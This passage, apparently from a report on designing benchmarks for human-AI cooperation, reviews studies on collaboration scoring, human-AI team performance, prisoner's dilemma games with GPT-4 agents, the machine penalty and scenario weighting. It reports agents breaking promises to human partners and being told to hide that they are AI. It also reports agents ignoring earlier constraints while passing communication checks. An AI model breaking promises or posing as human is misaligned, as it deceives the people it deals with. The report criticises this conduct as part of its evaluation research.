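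Omit shows that an agent can be considerate with little or no harm to the team's performance. Still, preference would be a risky score to use alone. If people like partners who score about as much as they do, a developer could make a strong agent more popular by slowing it down. The people in this experiment only stated a preference, whereas those in McKee and colleagues' third study had to play the next round as they had chosen. But McKee and colleagues found much the same pattern in stated and actual choices, so asking people may be a reasonable and easier substitute.

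### Scoring the task and the collaboration together

Testers can also check an agent's conduct against a list. *REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 101 tasks, such as data analysis and software engineering, that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Each task has two versions with the same final test. In one, the agent gets complete instructions at the start. In the other, a scripted user reveals the requirements gradually, changes some of them and corrects the agent. The user also tests the agent's judgement, for example by casually asking it to bundle files, some of them sensitive.

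The collaboration score covers five areas:

- whether the user can follow what the agent is doing
- whether the user can redirect it
- whether it checks its work and recovers from failures
- whether it is honest about risks and limits
- whether it leaves high-impact decisions to the user

Each task contains six of 51 types of situation, and the agent must satisfy every item on a situation's checklist to pass it. A type of situation scores 1 if the agent passes it at least 75% of the time, and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues average these scores within each of five areas, then across the areas, to get the collaboration score. The joint score is the collaboration score multiplied by the share of tasks completed with the user.

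The evaluation covered 33 configurations, with 11 models each running in three harnesses (the software through which a model issues commands). Claude Opus 5 in the Terminus-2 harness did best, completing 62.4% of the tasks and scoring 60.2% on collaboration, giving a joint score of 37.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness completed 49.5% but scored only 17.1% on collaboration, so its joint score was 8.5%. Anthropic and OpenAI now have stronger models, so these scores may soon be out of date.

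Involving a user barely changed the average success rate. In the one harness where Liu and colleagues made a detailed comparison, agents completed 46.8% of tasks with the user and 47.4% without. But the user's involvement turned failure into success in 17.9% of runs and success into failure in 18.5%. Agents nearly always followed a new request (98.8%), but kept to earlier constraints only 54.4% of the time and handled conflicting instructions well only 29.3% of the time. A user who saw only the agent's latest reply could easily have missed these failures. Agents whose finished work broke a constraint had often still passed every check on how they communicated.

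Among successful runs with a user, 91.0% failed at least one collaboration check. An agent could fail this often while passing most situations. If it passed each of six independent situations two-thirds of the time, it would fail at least one in 91% of runs. The 75% threshold exaggerates some differences. Each type of situation appears in only about a dozen tasks, so one task can decide whether that type scores 0 or 1.

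Multiplying the two scores stops an agent from making up for bad conduct by finishing more tasks. But an agent that completes 60% of tasks with a collaboration score of 20% gets the same 12% as one that completes 20% of tasks with a collaboration score of 60%. Users would have very different complaints about these agents, so a benchmark should publish both scores, as Liu and colleagues do.

### Is low reliance a fault?

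An agent that can make soup alone doesn't need a partner to pass it onions. Suppose two cooks working separately deliver five soups in the time allowed. If passing onions would have let them deliver seven, the team made two fewer soups because the cooks relied on each other so little. If they would still have delivered five, their low reliance did no harm, and neither had to wait for the other.

Biswas and colleagues regard low reliance as a weakness because an agent that ignores its partner can damage trust and cannot adapt to people who want to work together. They retrained agents with three of the methods, adding 0.3 times the number of constructive pairs to the task reward. Reliance went up and task performance stayed about the same. They take this as evidence that agents can learn to cooperate without doing worse at the task, but it also means that the extra passing did not produce noticeably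 more soup.

The measure also misses cooperation that consists of staying out of the way. In Mayer and colleagues' game, catching one target never makes it possible to catch another, so all five agents would have zero constructive pairs. Yet people could easily tell the considerate agents from the agent called Ignorant. With many targets on screen, people chose Divide, which worked in a separate half of the arena, 68% of the time, more than any other agent.

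Ignoring a partner's offers is harder to excuse. If a programmer tells an assistant that the login page is finished and the assistant writes another one, the programmer's work is wasted, even if the program runs perfectly. Biswas and colleagues paired the Overcooked agents HSP and FCP with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter. Both agents accepted none of its offers and earned no reward. So an agent that can do the whole task alone may still fail with a partner who expects to share it.

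A fairer score would measure how often an agent accepts an offer when that would improve the result or save the person work. In a game, a tester can estimate the benefit by replaying the same moment with the offer accepted. In real work, someone would have to judge it case by case. Raw counts of hand-overs are still useful when the task requires hand-overs, but an agent shouldn't lose marks for doing its own share independently.

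### What to compare a team with

Suppose a person and an agent together get 69% of answers right. Whether this is good depends on how well each would have done alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people classified items with the help of an AI system's predictions. The procedure and the system's accuracy were the same in both tasks below.

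| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Compared with the person | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

In both tasks, the person and the AI system together did better than the person alone, and the gain was larger for the hotel reviews. But the AI system would have done better on the reviews than the team did if nobody had overruled it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the system.

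They found the same split across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. They combined different measures using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Teams of a person and an AI beat people working alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by 0.23. When the person was better than the AI, the team beat the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

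Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find studies and extract the results. By late October 2026 they had gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so most studies cannot show whether the person's involvement helped. Comparing the team with the better of two measured scores also slightly favours the individual, because luck helps decide which score is higher.

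In the newer data, teams also did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This fits the view that partners can cooperate well without constantly relying on each other, but studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Explanations from the AI were linked to larger gains over the person alone, although the 2024 analysis found no clear effect. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, suggests that explanations may help more when people also find out whether their answers were right.

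A benchmark could also compare human-AI teams with teams of people. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) had teams assess whether published social science could be reproduced. The AI-assisted teams did better than the AI-led ones, but since they did not outperform the human-only teams, a research group that already had a team of people would have less reason to switch. The same comparison would help with Overcooked. Biswas and colleagues tested their agents with several kinds of partner but did not pair people with each other, so we don't know how many onions two students would have passed in the kitchen where passing was optional.

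Each comparison suits a different decision. A doctor who must make the diagnosis personally, for legal or ethical reasons, needs to know whether they do better with the agent than alone. A company deciding whether to automate a task should compare the team with the person or the agent alone, whichever does better. If it is choosing between an agent and a second employee, it should compare a person working with the agent to two people working together. A benchmark can support all three decisions by reporting each comparison separately instead of a single "improvement".

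### The case for testing teams

Most AI benchmarks test a model without any person involved. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. They argue that benchmarks direct research, so tests without people encourage developers to replace workers instead of making them more productive. Tests with people could also directly measure how helpful a system is and whether a user can understand what it is doing. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, also argue that the field should shift to evaluating human–AI teams, which they expect to lead to far better outcomes for society.

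The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, gives a simple way to report the results. If K is the amount of computation and L is the number of minutes of human time, a team's performance is

Y = f(K, L)

f(0, L) is what the person achieves alone, f(K, 0) is what the agent achieves alone, and the slope with respect to L is how much an extra minute of human time adds. Suppose an agent resolves 60 of 100 customer complaints alone, 75 with ten minutes of a person's help and 78 with twenty. Each of the first ten minutes adds 1.5 resolved complaints on average, and each of the next ten adds only 0.3. A manager could not work out from a single team score when to stop helping.

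A team evaluation that includes the agent's solo result would show whether the agent does better alone, and could show whether a different division of work fixes this. This addresses a possible objection, based on the meta-analyses, that testing teams could make a worse way of working look good if the agent alone often beats the team.

Cost is a more serious obstacle. Liu and colleagues ran each configuration three times on each task, for a total of 9,999 runs with the scripted user, each limited to ten hours. Few research groups could afford to replace the scripted user with a person in every run.

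People also vary in skill, effort and experience with AI, which makes the results noisy. If each person works with only one agent, a tester needs about 63 people per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two agents. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which could easily be the gap between two versions of the same model, takes about 390 people per agent. Letting each person try several agents reduces these numbers, but what people learn with one agent can then affect how they do with the next.

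The Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges that tests with people are expensive and their results hard to reproduce, and that many machine-learning teams have little experience designing experiments. Its own centaur evaluations are still in preparation. For now, testing with people makes the most sense when an agent is about to be widely used, or when a cheaper test has shown a difference large enough for a few dozen participants to confirm.

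## Scoring when interests conflict

When an agent's interests conflict with a person's, a tester can record how often the agent cooperates, how often the person cooperates with it, and how much the two earn together. An experiment with 1,152 students in China suggests that designers cannot assume an agent that does well on one of these scores will do well on all three, even though people often return kindness.

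### Three agents and their human partners

In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), students played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money. Mutual cooperation earned each player 70 points and mutual defection 40. If only one player defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10. Players never had the same partner twice, so nobody could punish a defector in a later round.

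Before choosing, the players exchanged two messages each, in their own words. They could promise to cooperate, but their promises were not binding.

Some students played each other. The rest played agents running on GPT-4, whose instructions differed only in the character they were to adopt:

- The cooperative agent cared about its partner's payoff and feelings, and was there to assist.
- The fair agent wanted to maximise its own payoff and also cared about fairness, but put its own interests somewhat ahead of its partner's.
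- The selfish agent cared only about its own payoff.

The instructions never told an agent which option to choose or whether to keep its word. In half of the sessions, students knew from the start whether their partners were people or "intelligent machines", while in the rest they knew only that they might meet either. Each combination of partner and setting had 144 students. The table covers the sessions in which students knew their partners' type. Its last column gives the gap in percentage points and in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

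| Partner | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements the student broke | Agreements the partner broke | Student's cooperation rate compared with human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 75.5% | 45.2% | 45.2% | – |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | −3.8 points (d = 0.11) |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% | −16.9 points (d = 0.52) |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% | −26.5 points (d = 0.97) |

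Multiplying the first two columns gives the approximate share of all rounds in which students agreed to cooperate and then did so. This was about 40% with another student or a fair agent, 26% with a cooperative agent and 17% with a selfish one.

The cooperative agent cooperated much more than the fair agent (d = 1.32) and kept every promise, so it wins easily if the tester scores the agent's own choices. But students cooperated 13 points more with the fair agent, which therefore wins if the tester scores the students' choices. The fair agent was also the only one with which students cooperated nearly as much as they did with each other.

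The size of the gap is less certain. The 3.8-point difference was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from about 5 points above the human rate to 13 points below. With students as varied as these, a test would need about 580 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points. Benchmark designers who plan to report "human-level" cooperation should therefore state in advance how large a gap they would accept.

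The promise-breaking rates also give a rough estimate of the third score, the joint payoff. The estimate is the average points per round after the players agreed to cooperate, assuming each then chose independently.

| Partner | Partner's points | Student's points | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 51 | 51 | 103 |
| Fair agent | 38 | 71 | 109 |
| Cooperative agent | 29 | 77 | 106 |
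| Selfish agent | 41 | 46 | 87 |

The fair agent has a slightly higher joint payoff than the cooperative one, even if the choices were not independent. Students earned a higher joint payoff with either agent than with another student, mostly because the agents kept their promises more often. The points were split very unevenly with the cooperative agent, as students took 77 of the 106 points the pair earned. A student would therefore do best with that agent as a partner. A company that wanted an agent to play for it would do slightly better with the selfish one, and better still with one that drew as much cooperation as a student did.

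### Should a benchmark reward broken promises?

Wang and colleagues think the fair agent succeeded because it behaved like a person. It was willing to cooperate but ready to stop if it doubted the other side would cooperate too, a pattern known as strong reciprocity. Experts who read the agents' reasoning judged that fair agents broke promises mainly because they feared being cheated or disliked an unequal result, while selfish agents mostly did so to gain points.

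Across all three agents, students' cooperation first rose with the share of promises their partners broke, then fell. Based on the published coefficients, it peaked when partners broke about 18% of their promises. Taken at face value, this would mean that a benchmark that scores agents by how much people cooperate with them would favour one that breaks almost one promise in five.

There are good reasons to be cautious about it. Students who played fair agents saw an average of only 0.8 broken promises over ten rounds. If the breaches were spread randomly, about four in ten of these students never saw one. The curve is also weak evidence, because the agents that broke no promises were mostly the cooperative ones, which also differed from the fair ones in what they wrote and how they came across. Students rated the fair agents as more intelligent, and intelligence ratings predicted cooperation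 much better than trustworthiness ratings did.

In the sessions where students knew what their partner was, the group paired with fair agents was in Xi'an, while the other three groups were in Kunming. Differences between the two student populations could therefore also explain some of the 13-point gap between the fair and cooperative agents. When students did not know what their partner was, the gap shrank to 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

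*When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023) found that when a partner proposed cooperation and kept its commitment across trials, about 60% to 80% of participants committed to cooperate and did so, whether the partner was a person or an AI. Reliability may matter more when people can see the same partner keep its word repeatedly than when they have a new partner each time.

Wang and colleagues did not test an agent that was as wary as the fair one but never made a promise it would not keep. Such an agent could say that it had not decided, or ask for reassurance before committing itself. Testing it would show whether the fair agent's broken promises won any extra cooperation. If they did, a designer would have to decide how much honesty to give up for that cooperation.

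Even then, rewarding broken promises would be a mistake. A student who keeps an agreement that the agent breaks gets 10 points instead of 70, and the agent used its promise to get that student to cooperate. The standard for agents should be zero broken promises, even though students broke 45% of their agreements with each other. One model may deal with millions of people, and if it tends to break one promise in ten, it will do so across all of those dealings. An agent also does not need to lie to protect its principal. In this game, defecting after declining to promise protects the principal just as well as defecting after promising.

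A benchmark can score promise-keeping separately and set a minimum that an agent must meet, however much cooperation it gets from its partners. The rule needs some exceptions. Withdrawing from a deal that a partner has already broken is hardly a breach. An agent also should not honour an agreement between petrol stations to keep prices high, though it should not have made one in the first place.

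### The machine penalty

People may also have cooperated less with the cooperative agent because it was a machine. The machine penalty is the amount by which people cooperate less with a machine than with another person. It also appears on the road, where Wang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers are more likely to refuse the right of way at a junction to an autonomous vehicle than to another driver.

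Distrust does not explain this behavior very well. LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* describes nine experiments in which nearly 2,000 participants expected artificial agents to be as cooperative as people, but exploited the agents more than they exploited people. The students in China seem to have done the same. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the cooperative agent's trustworthiness at 2.4 and their fellow students' at −0.6, yet they broke 68% of their agreements with the agent and 45% of their agreements with each other.

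The fair agent may have made up for the penalty through good conduct without removing it. Students cooperated with it about as much as with each other, but it kept its promises far more often than they did. If they had treated it like a person with the same record, they might have cooperated with it more than with each other.

A fairer comparison matches the machine with a person who performs equally well. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies of this kind and combined 468 effect sizes from 146 of them. The table gives Hedges' g for the responses closest to cooperation. A negative number means people showed less of the behaviour with machines than with other people.

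| Response | Studies | Difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Moral engagement, such as acting morally or feeling guilt | 8 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | 13 | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |

The penalty is large when people can choose to be generous, as in a dictator game, where one player decides how much money to give the other. It is small or absent when they have to anticipate what their partner will do. People may care less about a machine's payoff but still expect it to respond to theirs. That would explain why they give it less when they get nothing in return, but still cooperate with it when they benefit from doing so.

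It would also explain why the penalty was so visible in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where students had a new partner every round and so had little to gain from cooperating except the satisfaction of treating someone decently. However, the review's strategic category mixes several kinds of game, and the studies date from 2003 to 2024, so many of them tested machines far simpler than current agents. The size of the penalty also varies between countries.

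People do seem to mind when a machine treats them badly. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments with more than 6,000 participants in which people gave up their own money to punish unfair machines as often as they did to punish unfair people. Together with the evidence on exploitation, this suggests that an agent may earn less goodwill than a person for behaving well and lose just as much for behaving badly.

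The mere availability of AI can also affect cooperation. *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (Kube, 2026) used a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a common pot that benefits everybody. Participants who could not use AI contributed less when they knew that others in the group might consult it, and they expected the others to contribute less too. The share of people who match what others give stayed about the same, so participants may have given less because they expected others to give less. A tester who added an AI adviser to a group and saw contributions fall could easily blame the advice, even if nobody had asked for any.

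### Is it the agent or the person?

Suppose a benchmark reports that people cooperate with an agent in 40% of rounds and with each other in 50%. The agent may have behaved worse than a person would have, or people may have treated it worse than they would treat a person who behaved the same way. A developer can train the agent to behave differently if its behavior is the problem, but if people are treating it worse, training it to be nicer may only make it easier to exploit.

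The simplest improvement is to publish both parties' choices. Any test of this kind already records them, so the only drawback is a more complicated results table. A combined figure can be very misleading. Crandall and colleagues judged S++ partly by how often it and a human partner both cooperated, and *Human-AI Cooperation*, a research group's summary of its work, describes algorithms that cooperate with people at levels that "rival human cooperation". But a pair can reach the human level of mutual cooperation in more than one way. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the cooperative agent and its partner both cooperated after 32% of their agreements. Two students would have done so after about 30%, if their choices were independent. The agent looks as good as a person on this measure only because it kept every promise, which made up for partners who broke most of theirs.

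Publishing both sides shows who defected, but not why. To find that out, a tester can keep the agent the same and change what people believe about it. Here is an invented example, with the share of rounds in which people cooperate:

| | People are told "your partner is a person" | People are told "your partner is an AI" |
|---|---|---|
| The partner is a person | 50% | 35% |
| The partner is the agent | 55% | 40% |

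Across each row, the AI label lowers the rate by 15 points, which is the machine penalty. Down each column, the agent's rate is 5 points higher than that of a person with the same label, so its conduct is better. A tester who told everybody the truth about their partner would see only the 50% and the 40%, and would conclude that the agent was 10 points worse.

The other two cells require lying to participants. Many economics laboratories forbid this, partly because people who expect to be deceived stop believing their instructions, which spoils later experiments. Participants can also be upset to learn that they were lied to about whether they were talking to a person, particularly after a long or personal conversation. Ethics committees sometimes approve such studies if the researchers explain the deception afterwards, but a benchmark that developers run on every new model would deceive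 a great many people.

A label can also convey more than the tester intends. Bazazi et al. (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, had 402 participants play a prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as AI or human and given different genders. If a tester calls the agent "Claude" in one condition and "Anna" in the other, the comparison mixes the effect of being a machine with that of being a woman.

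The same program can behave differently when it is labelled an AI. If people are ruder to a partner they believe is an AI, the agent may become more guarded, and the label will then affect its later choices too. A tester can prevent this by scripting the agent's messages and moves, but will then learn little about how the agent would behave by itself.

Wang and colleagues left the label vague in half of their sessions, which avoids the lie. The cooperative agent fell 6 points short of human pairs in those sessions, compared with 17 points when students knew what their partner was. The 11-point difference may not be due to the label alone, because the two groups of students also came from different cities. Students given the vague label were also good at guessing. When they rated whether their partners were human on a scale from −3 to 3, they averaged 1.4 after playing people and about −1.2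 after playing agents. People given a vague label will therefore form their own view of what their partner is, and an agent that writes like a machine will still suffer some of the penalty.

Another honest option is to vary the odds. The tester tells one group that 20% of partners are agents and another group that 80% are, and makes both statements true. People who meet the agent then face the same program in both groups, but with different expectations. This requires a much larger experiment. If the penalty grows in proportion to people's suspicion, this comparison captures only 60% of it, so the tester needs about 2.8 times as many encounters with the agent to detect it. Those encounters also take more participants to collect, because only one person in five meets an agent in the 20% group.

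Most of these experiments also leave out the principal, the person the agent acts for. When a student exploits an agent in a game, usually no person loses money, whereas a car owner who exploits a dealer's chatbot takes money from the dealer. A study covered in PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) had ChatGPT make decisions for one of two human players, both of whom received the payout, and varied whether the other player knew. As the article's title indicates, knowing about the AI damaged trust even though a person stood to gain or lose. According to PsyPost, some conditions hid the handover completely, so this design has the concealment problem too. But paying the agent's winnings to a real person would be an easy improvement for any benchmark of agents that act for somebody.

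Whether to correct a score for the penalty depends on who will use the score. A company deciding whether to let an agent negotiate with its suppliers wants the uncorrected result, because the suppliers will know they are dealing with an AI and may treat it differently. A developer comparing two models wants to know how the models themselves behaved. If both models carried the same label and met similar people, the penalty affects both, and the developer may not need to estimate it. The penalty can still distort the comparison if people exploit the gentler model more, as the results for the fair and cooperative agents suggest.

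Scoring an agent on how much people cooperate with it gives it a reason to hide that it is an AI. Wang and colleagues note that concealing a machine's nature can reduce the penalty but may count as deception. They told their own agents not to reveal that they were AI, although half of the students knew anyway. The simplest safeguard is to tell participants which players are AI before play begins, so that an agent gains nothing by pretending to be human. If the test can't disclose this, an agent that claims to be human should fail, however much cooperation it gets.

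### How an agent responds to being exploited

A scripted partner lets a tester see what an agent does when its partner takes advantage of it. For example, in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 30 points for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector earns 37 and the other player 0. The partner cooperates for three rounds, defects for two, then cooperates for the last five regardless of what the agent does. The agent does not know the script.

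| Agent's rule | Agent's points in the two bad rounds | Rounds before it cooperates again | Agent's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 | 240 | 314 |
| Tit-for-tat | 17 | 1 | 264 | 264 |
| Grim trigger | 17 | Never | 292 | 144 |
| Always defect | 34 | Never | 330 | 34 |

The agent's total payoff would be a very poor score here. The agent that always defects comes first and the one that never forgives comes second, because the scripted partner keeps cooperating with them when a person would probably have stopped. The joint payoff is no better, since the agent that lets itself be exploited comes first.

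The middle columns are more useful. They show how much the agent protected itself while the partner was defecting, and how soon it accepted the partner's return to cooperation. Tit-for-tat does reasonably well on both. Grim trigger protects itself equally well but misses five rounds of possible cooperation. This is a realistic worry, as Anwar and Georgalos note that GPT-4 tended to be unforgiving after a single defection. A fuller test would vary how long the partner defects and include a partner who defects once by accident and apologises, since an agent that punishes a mistake as harshly as deliberate defection will lose partners it could have kept.

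An agent that can send messages has other ways to respond. In the car sale, an owner might agree a price and then demand another $500 on the day of collection. The chatbot could give in, hold the owner to the agreement, offer to split the difference or cancel the sale. A tester could score how much the chatbot's principal lost, whether a deal was still possible afterwards, and whether the chatbot lied or made threats to get its way. Holding firm politely should score well even if the owner walks out, because an owner who insists on the full $500 leaves the chatbot no good option.

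It is not clear that an agent should resist exploitation at all. In the mathematical model in *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma*, AI agents that helped everyone, including defectors, could produce more cooperation among a population of human-like players than agents that were selective about whom they helped. If real people behaved like these players, a benchmark that penalised unconditional generosity would discourage agents that were good for everyone around them.

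The students in Wang and colleagues' experiment did not behave like this over ten rounds. They cooperated less with the agent that always cooperated than with the fair agent or with each other. A model of how habits spread through a population may still capture effects too slow to appear in a laboratory session, but whoever deploys the agent bears the losses in the meantime. A charity might gladly deploy an agent that helps people who give nothing back, but a small business would soon switch off an agent that earned 29 points a round when refusing to cooperate would have guaranteed at least 40.

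Scripted partners cost almost nothing to run and deceive nobody if no people take part, but they exploit the agent only in ways their designer thought of. To find other ways, testers can tell people that the agent is an AI and pay them according to how much they get out of it. This requires no false labels, and the incentive makes it clear why people are defecting. Each new model needs new participants, because people who have learned to exploit one agent will start with an advantage against the next.

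## How much each kind of situation should weigh

Suppose agent A scores 0.95 in situations where its interests agree with its partner's and 0.30 where they conflict, while agent B scores 0.80 and 0.70. If conflicts make up a share p of the test, A has the higher average as long as

0.15 × (1 − p) > 0.40 × p

which holds when p is below about 27%. If the designer decides that each conflict should count three times as much as any other situation, the threshold falls to about 11%.

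| Share of conflicts in the test | A | B | A, conflicts counted three times | B, conflicts counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

Each agent's behavior is the same in every row, so the ranking depends only on the weights. Benchmark designers seldom defend the weights they use. They could count every scenario equally, weight situations by how often they occur or how much is at stake, or publish the scores without combining them.

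### Counting every scenario equally

A plain average over all scenarios weights each kind of situation by how many scenarios the designers happened to write for it. With 40 shared-interest scenarios and 10 conflicts, agent A leads agent B by 0.82 to 0.78. If somebody adds ten more versions of one conflict, such as haggling over a crate of apples, B leads by 0.77 to 0.73.

Designers may also write the scenarios that researchers find most interesting. Balliet, Molho and colleagues (2021), in *Prosocial and punishment behaviors in everyday life*, note that laboratory research has concentrated on strangers whose interests conflict, because cooperation is hardest to explain in those cases. A benchmark that takes its games from this research will concentrate on the same situations.

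Averaging within each class of situation before averaging across classes keeps near-copies from giving their class extra weight. But the result then depends on how the designer draws the classes. With one class for shared interests and one for conflicts, B wins. If the designer splits shared interests into coding, scheduling and research, conflicts drop from half of the score to a quarter, and A wins by 0.79 to 0.78.

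Psychologists have some evidence on which differences between situations people notice. In *How do people think about interdependence?*, Gerpott, Balliet and colleagues (2018) wrote 242 statements describing six dimensions from an existing theory. People could reliably tell situations apart on five of the six. The examples in the table are invented.

| Dimension | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual dependence | An agent and a person work on separate documents | They edit the same program |
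| Power of one side over the other | Two neighbours' agents arrange a swap | A bank's agent decides whether to waive a customer's fee |
| Conflict | Both want a working program | Each extra dollar for one costs the other a dollar |
| Effect on future dealings | A single sale to a passing tourist | A monthly negotiation with the same supplier |
| Certainty about what the other side wants | A car owner doesn't know the dealer's limit | Both players can see the payoff table |

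People's ratings on these dimensions explained 24% of the variation in cooperation beyond what a rival model of situations explained. People could not reliably distinguish one of the dimensions, coordination, which is how far each side has to adjust to what the other does. Coordination still matters for a benchmark, since two drivers can crash without noticing that they had a coordination problem.

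Splitting each of the five dimensions into high and low would give 32 classes, and few benchmarks have enough scenarios to fill them all. But a designer who sorts situations only by conflict should at least check that the conflicts don't all involve strangers who will never meet again.

### How often interests conflict in daily life

If designers weight situations by how often they occur, the average score estimates how well an agent will do in a typical interaction. Columbus, Molho and colleagues (2020), in *Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life*, measured these frequencies for people in the Netherlands. They sent participants a short survey seven times a day for a week, asking about the latest situation each had shared with someone else.

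In one study, 139 couples reported 6,766 situations with their partners. In the other, 284 individuals reported 7,248 situations with anyone, including colleagues and strangers. Participants in both studies rated how much their interests conflicted in each situation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Couples rated only 7.25% of their situations above the midpoint, and individuals 9.45%.

Cooperation was common too. People said their own behaviour had left the other person worse off in only about 5% of situations, and that the other person's behaviour had left them worse off in about 7%. For each standard deviation of extra conflict, they reported 0.28 standard deviations less cooperation from themselves and 0.32 less from the other person. Mutual dependence had a much smaller, positive association with cooperation, and power on its own had no association with it.

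Self-reports like these could reflect a bad mood, which might make people see both more conflict and less kindness. For the couples, Columbus and colleagues could check this by comparing one partner's rating of the conflict with the other partner's account of how the first had behaved. The association was weaker (0.13) but still clear.

The individuals also played four games for money and rated them on the same scale. In chicken, each player wants the other to give way, but both do worst if neither gives way. In the maximising difference game, both do best by cooperating, and the only reason to defect is to finish ahead of the other player.

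| Game | Average conflict rating | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.23 | 56% |
| Chicken | 3.20 | 79% |
| Stag hunt | 2.25 | 82% |
| Maximising difference | 2.12 | 89% |

The most common kind of daily situation had ratings close to those of the stag hunt, where nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator. No single game covered the variety of situations people reported.

With conflicts at 9.45% of the test, agent A beats agent B by 0.89 to 0.79. But the true share of conflicts is probably higher than 9.45%. Conflict ratings for the prisoner's dilemma itself averaged only 3.23, so if they were spread symmetrically, about half of the players rated it at or below the midpoint. Columbus and colleagues also point out that people may see little conflict in a situation because they care about each other or expect to meet again. An agent in the same situation might have neither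 reason to cooperate.

The larger problem is that these frequencies come from people's lives, and agents do different work. Only about 10% of the individuals' situations involved strangers, and they reported somewhat more conflict with strangers than with partners or friends. A dealer's chatbot talks almost entirely to strangers, mostly about price. B is clearly the better choice for that chatbot, while a programmer looking for an assistant would do better with A.

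Developers could better estimate how often each kind of situation occurs by using records of how people use their agents. These records would still leave out some of the people affected. For example, if an assistant reserves every table in town for one user, its log would include that user's satisfaction but not the other people who couldn't get a table.

### How much is at stake

If a benchmark weights situations only by how often they occur, each choice of a pub counts as much as each negotiation over severance pay. A designer can correct for this by multiplying each situation's frequency by its stakes. If conflicts are as frequent as the Dutch individuals reported, each one would have to count about 3.6 times as much as any other situation for B to overtake A.

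It isn't obvious that conflicts deserve so much extra weight. In a pilot study, Columbus and colleagues found that people rated situations as more important when they depended more on each other, but importance was unrelated to conflict. However, a partner's cooperation was more strongly linked to trust when conflict was high than when it was low, with coefficients of 0.11 and 0.04. If trust between couples is what matters, that would support counting conflicts nearly three times as much, but it would not help a designer decide how to weigh a financial loss such as a month's rent.

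Goldstein (1992), in *A Conflict-Cooperation Scale for WEIS Events Data*, asked a small panel of international relations academics to rate very different types of events between countries on a single scale. *Goldstein Scale for WEIS Data* lists a military attack at −10.0, a threat of force at −7.0, a meeting at 1.0, praise at 3.4 and economic aid at 7.4. Researchers can then add up or average each month's scores to see whether relations between two countries are improving.

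The numbers look odd when taken literally. Three statements of praise add up to 10.2, which more than cancels a military attack. Military assistance has the highest cooperation score, 8.3, even though it may help one country attack another.

Averaging hostile and cooperative events can mislead. A country with 15 violent attacks and 25 press conferences promoting peace talks in a month can average close to 0, and so can a country where nothing happened. The ICEWS Working Group's *Building Datasets with TABARI Output* (2010), which gives this example, suggests adding up hostile and cooperative events separately, or counting events in four categories: verbal conflict, material conflict, verbal cooperation and material cooperation.

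The group also compared these methods on events between Israelis and Palestinians from 1979 to 2009. The average score in one month explained only about 1% of the variation in material conflict (attacks and other violence) the next month. The sum explained 53%, and the four separate counts explained 67%. Much of this advantage comes from recording how much happened, which the average doesn't do, since the total number of events explained 59% by itself.

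An agent's score could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a tester gives 1 point for each considerate message and subtracts 10 for a lie about the price. A chatbot that sends twelve considerate messages and tells one lie scores 2, while a terse chatbot that sends one considerate message and tells the truth scores 1. Training agents on this score would produce more considerate messages but no fewer lies. A larger penalty would only raise the number of considerate messages needed to offset a lie.

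Stakes still help to decide how much to test each kind of situation. If an agent will rarely handle evictions but could do great harm when it does, the designer should include enough evictions to measure its behaviour reliably. Those results don't have to go into the same average as the results from pub bookings.

### Separate scores and minimum scores

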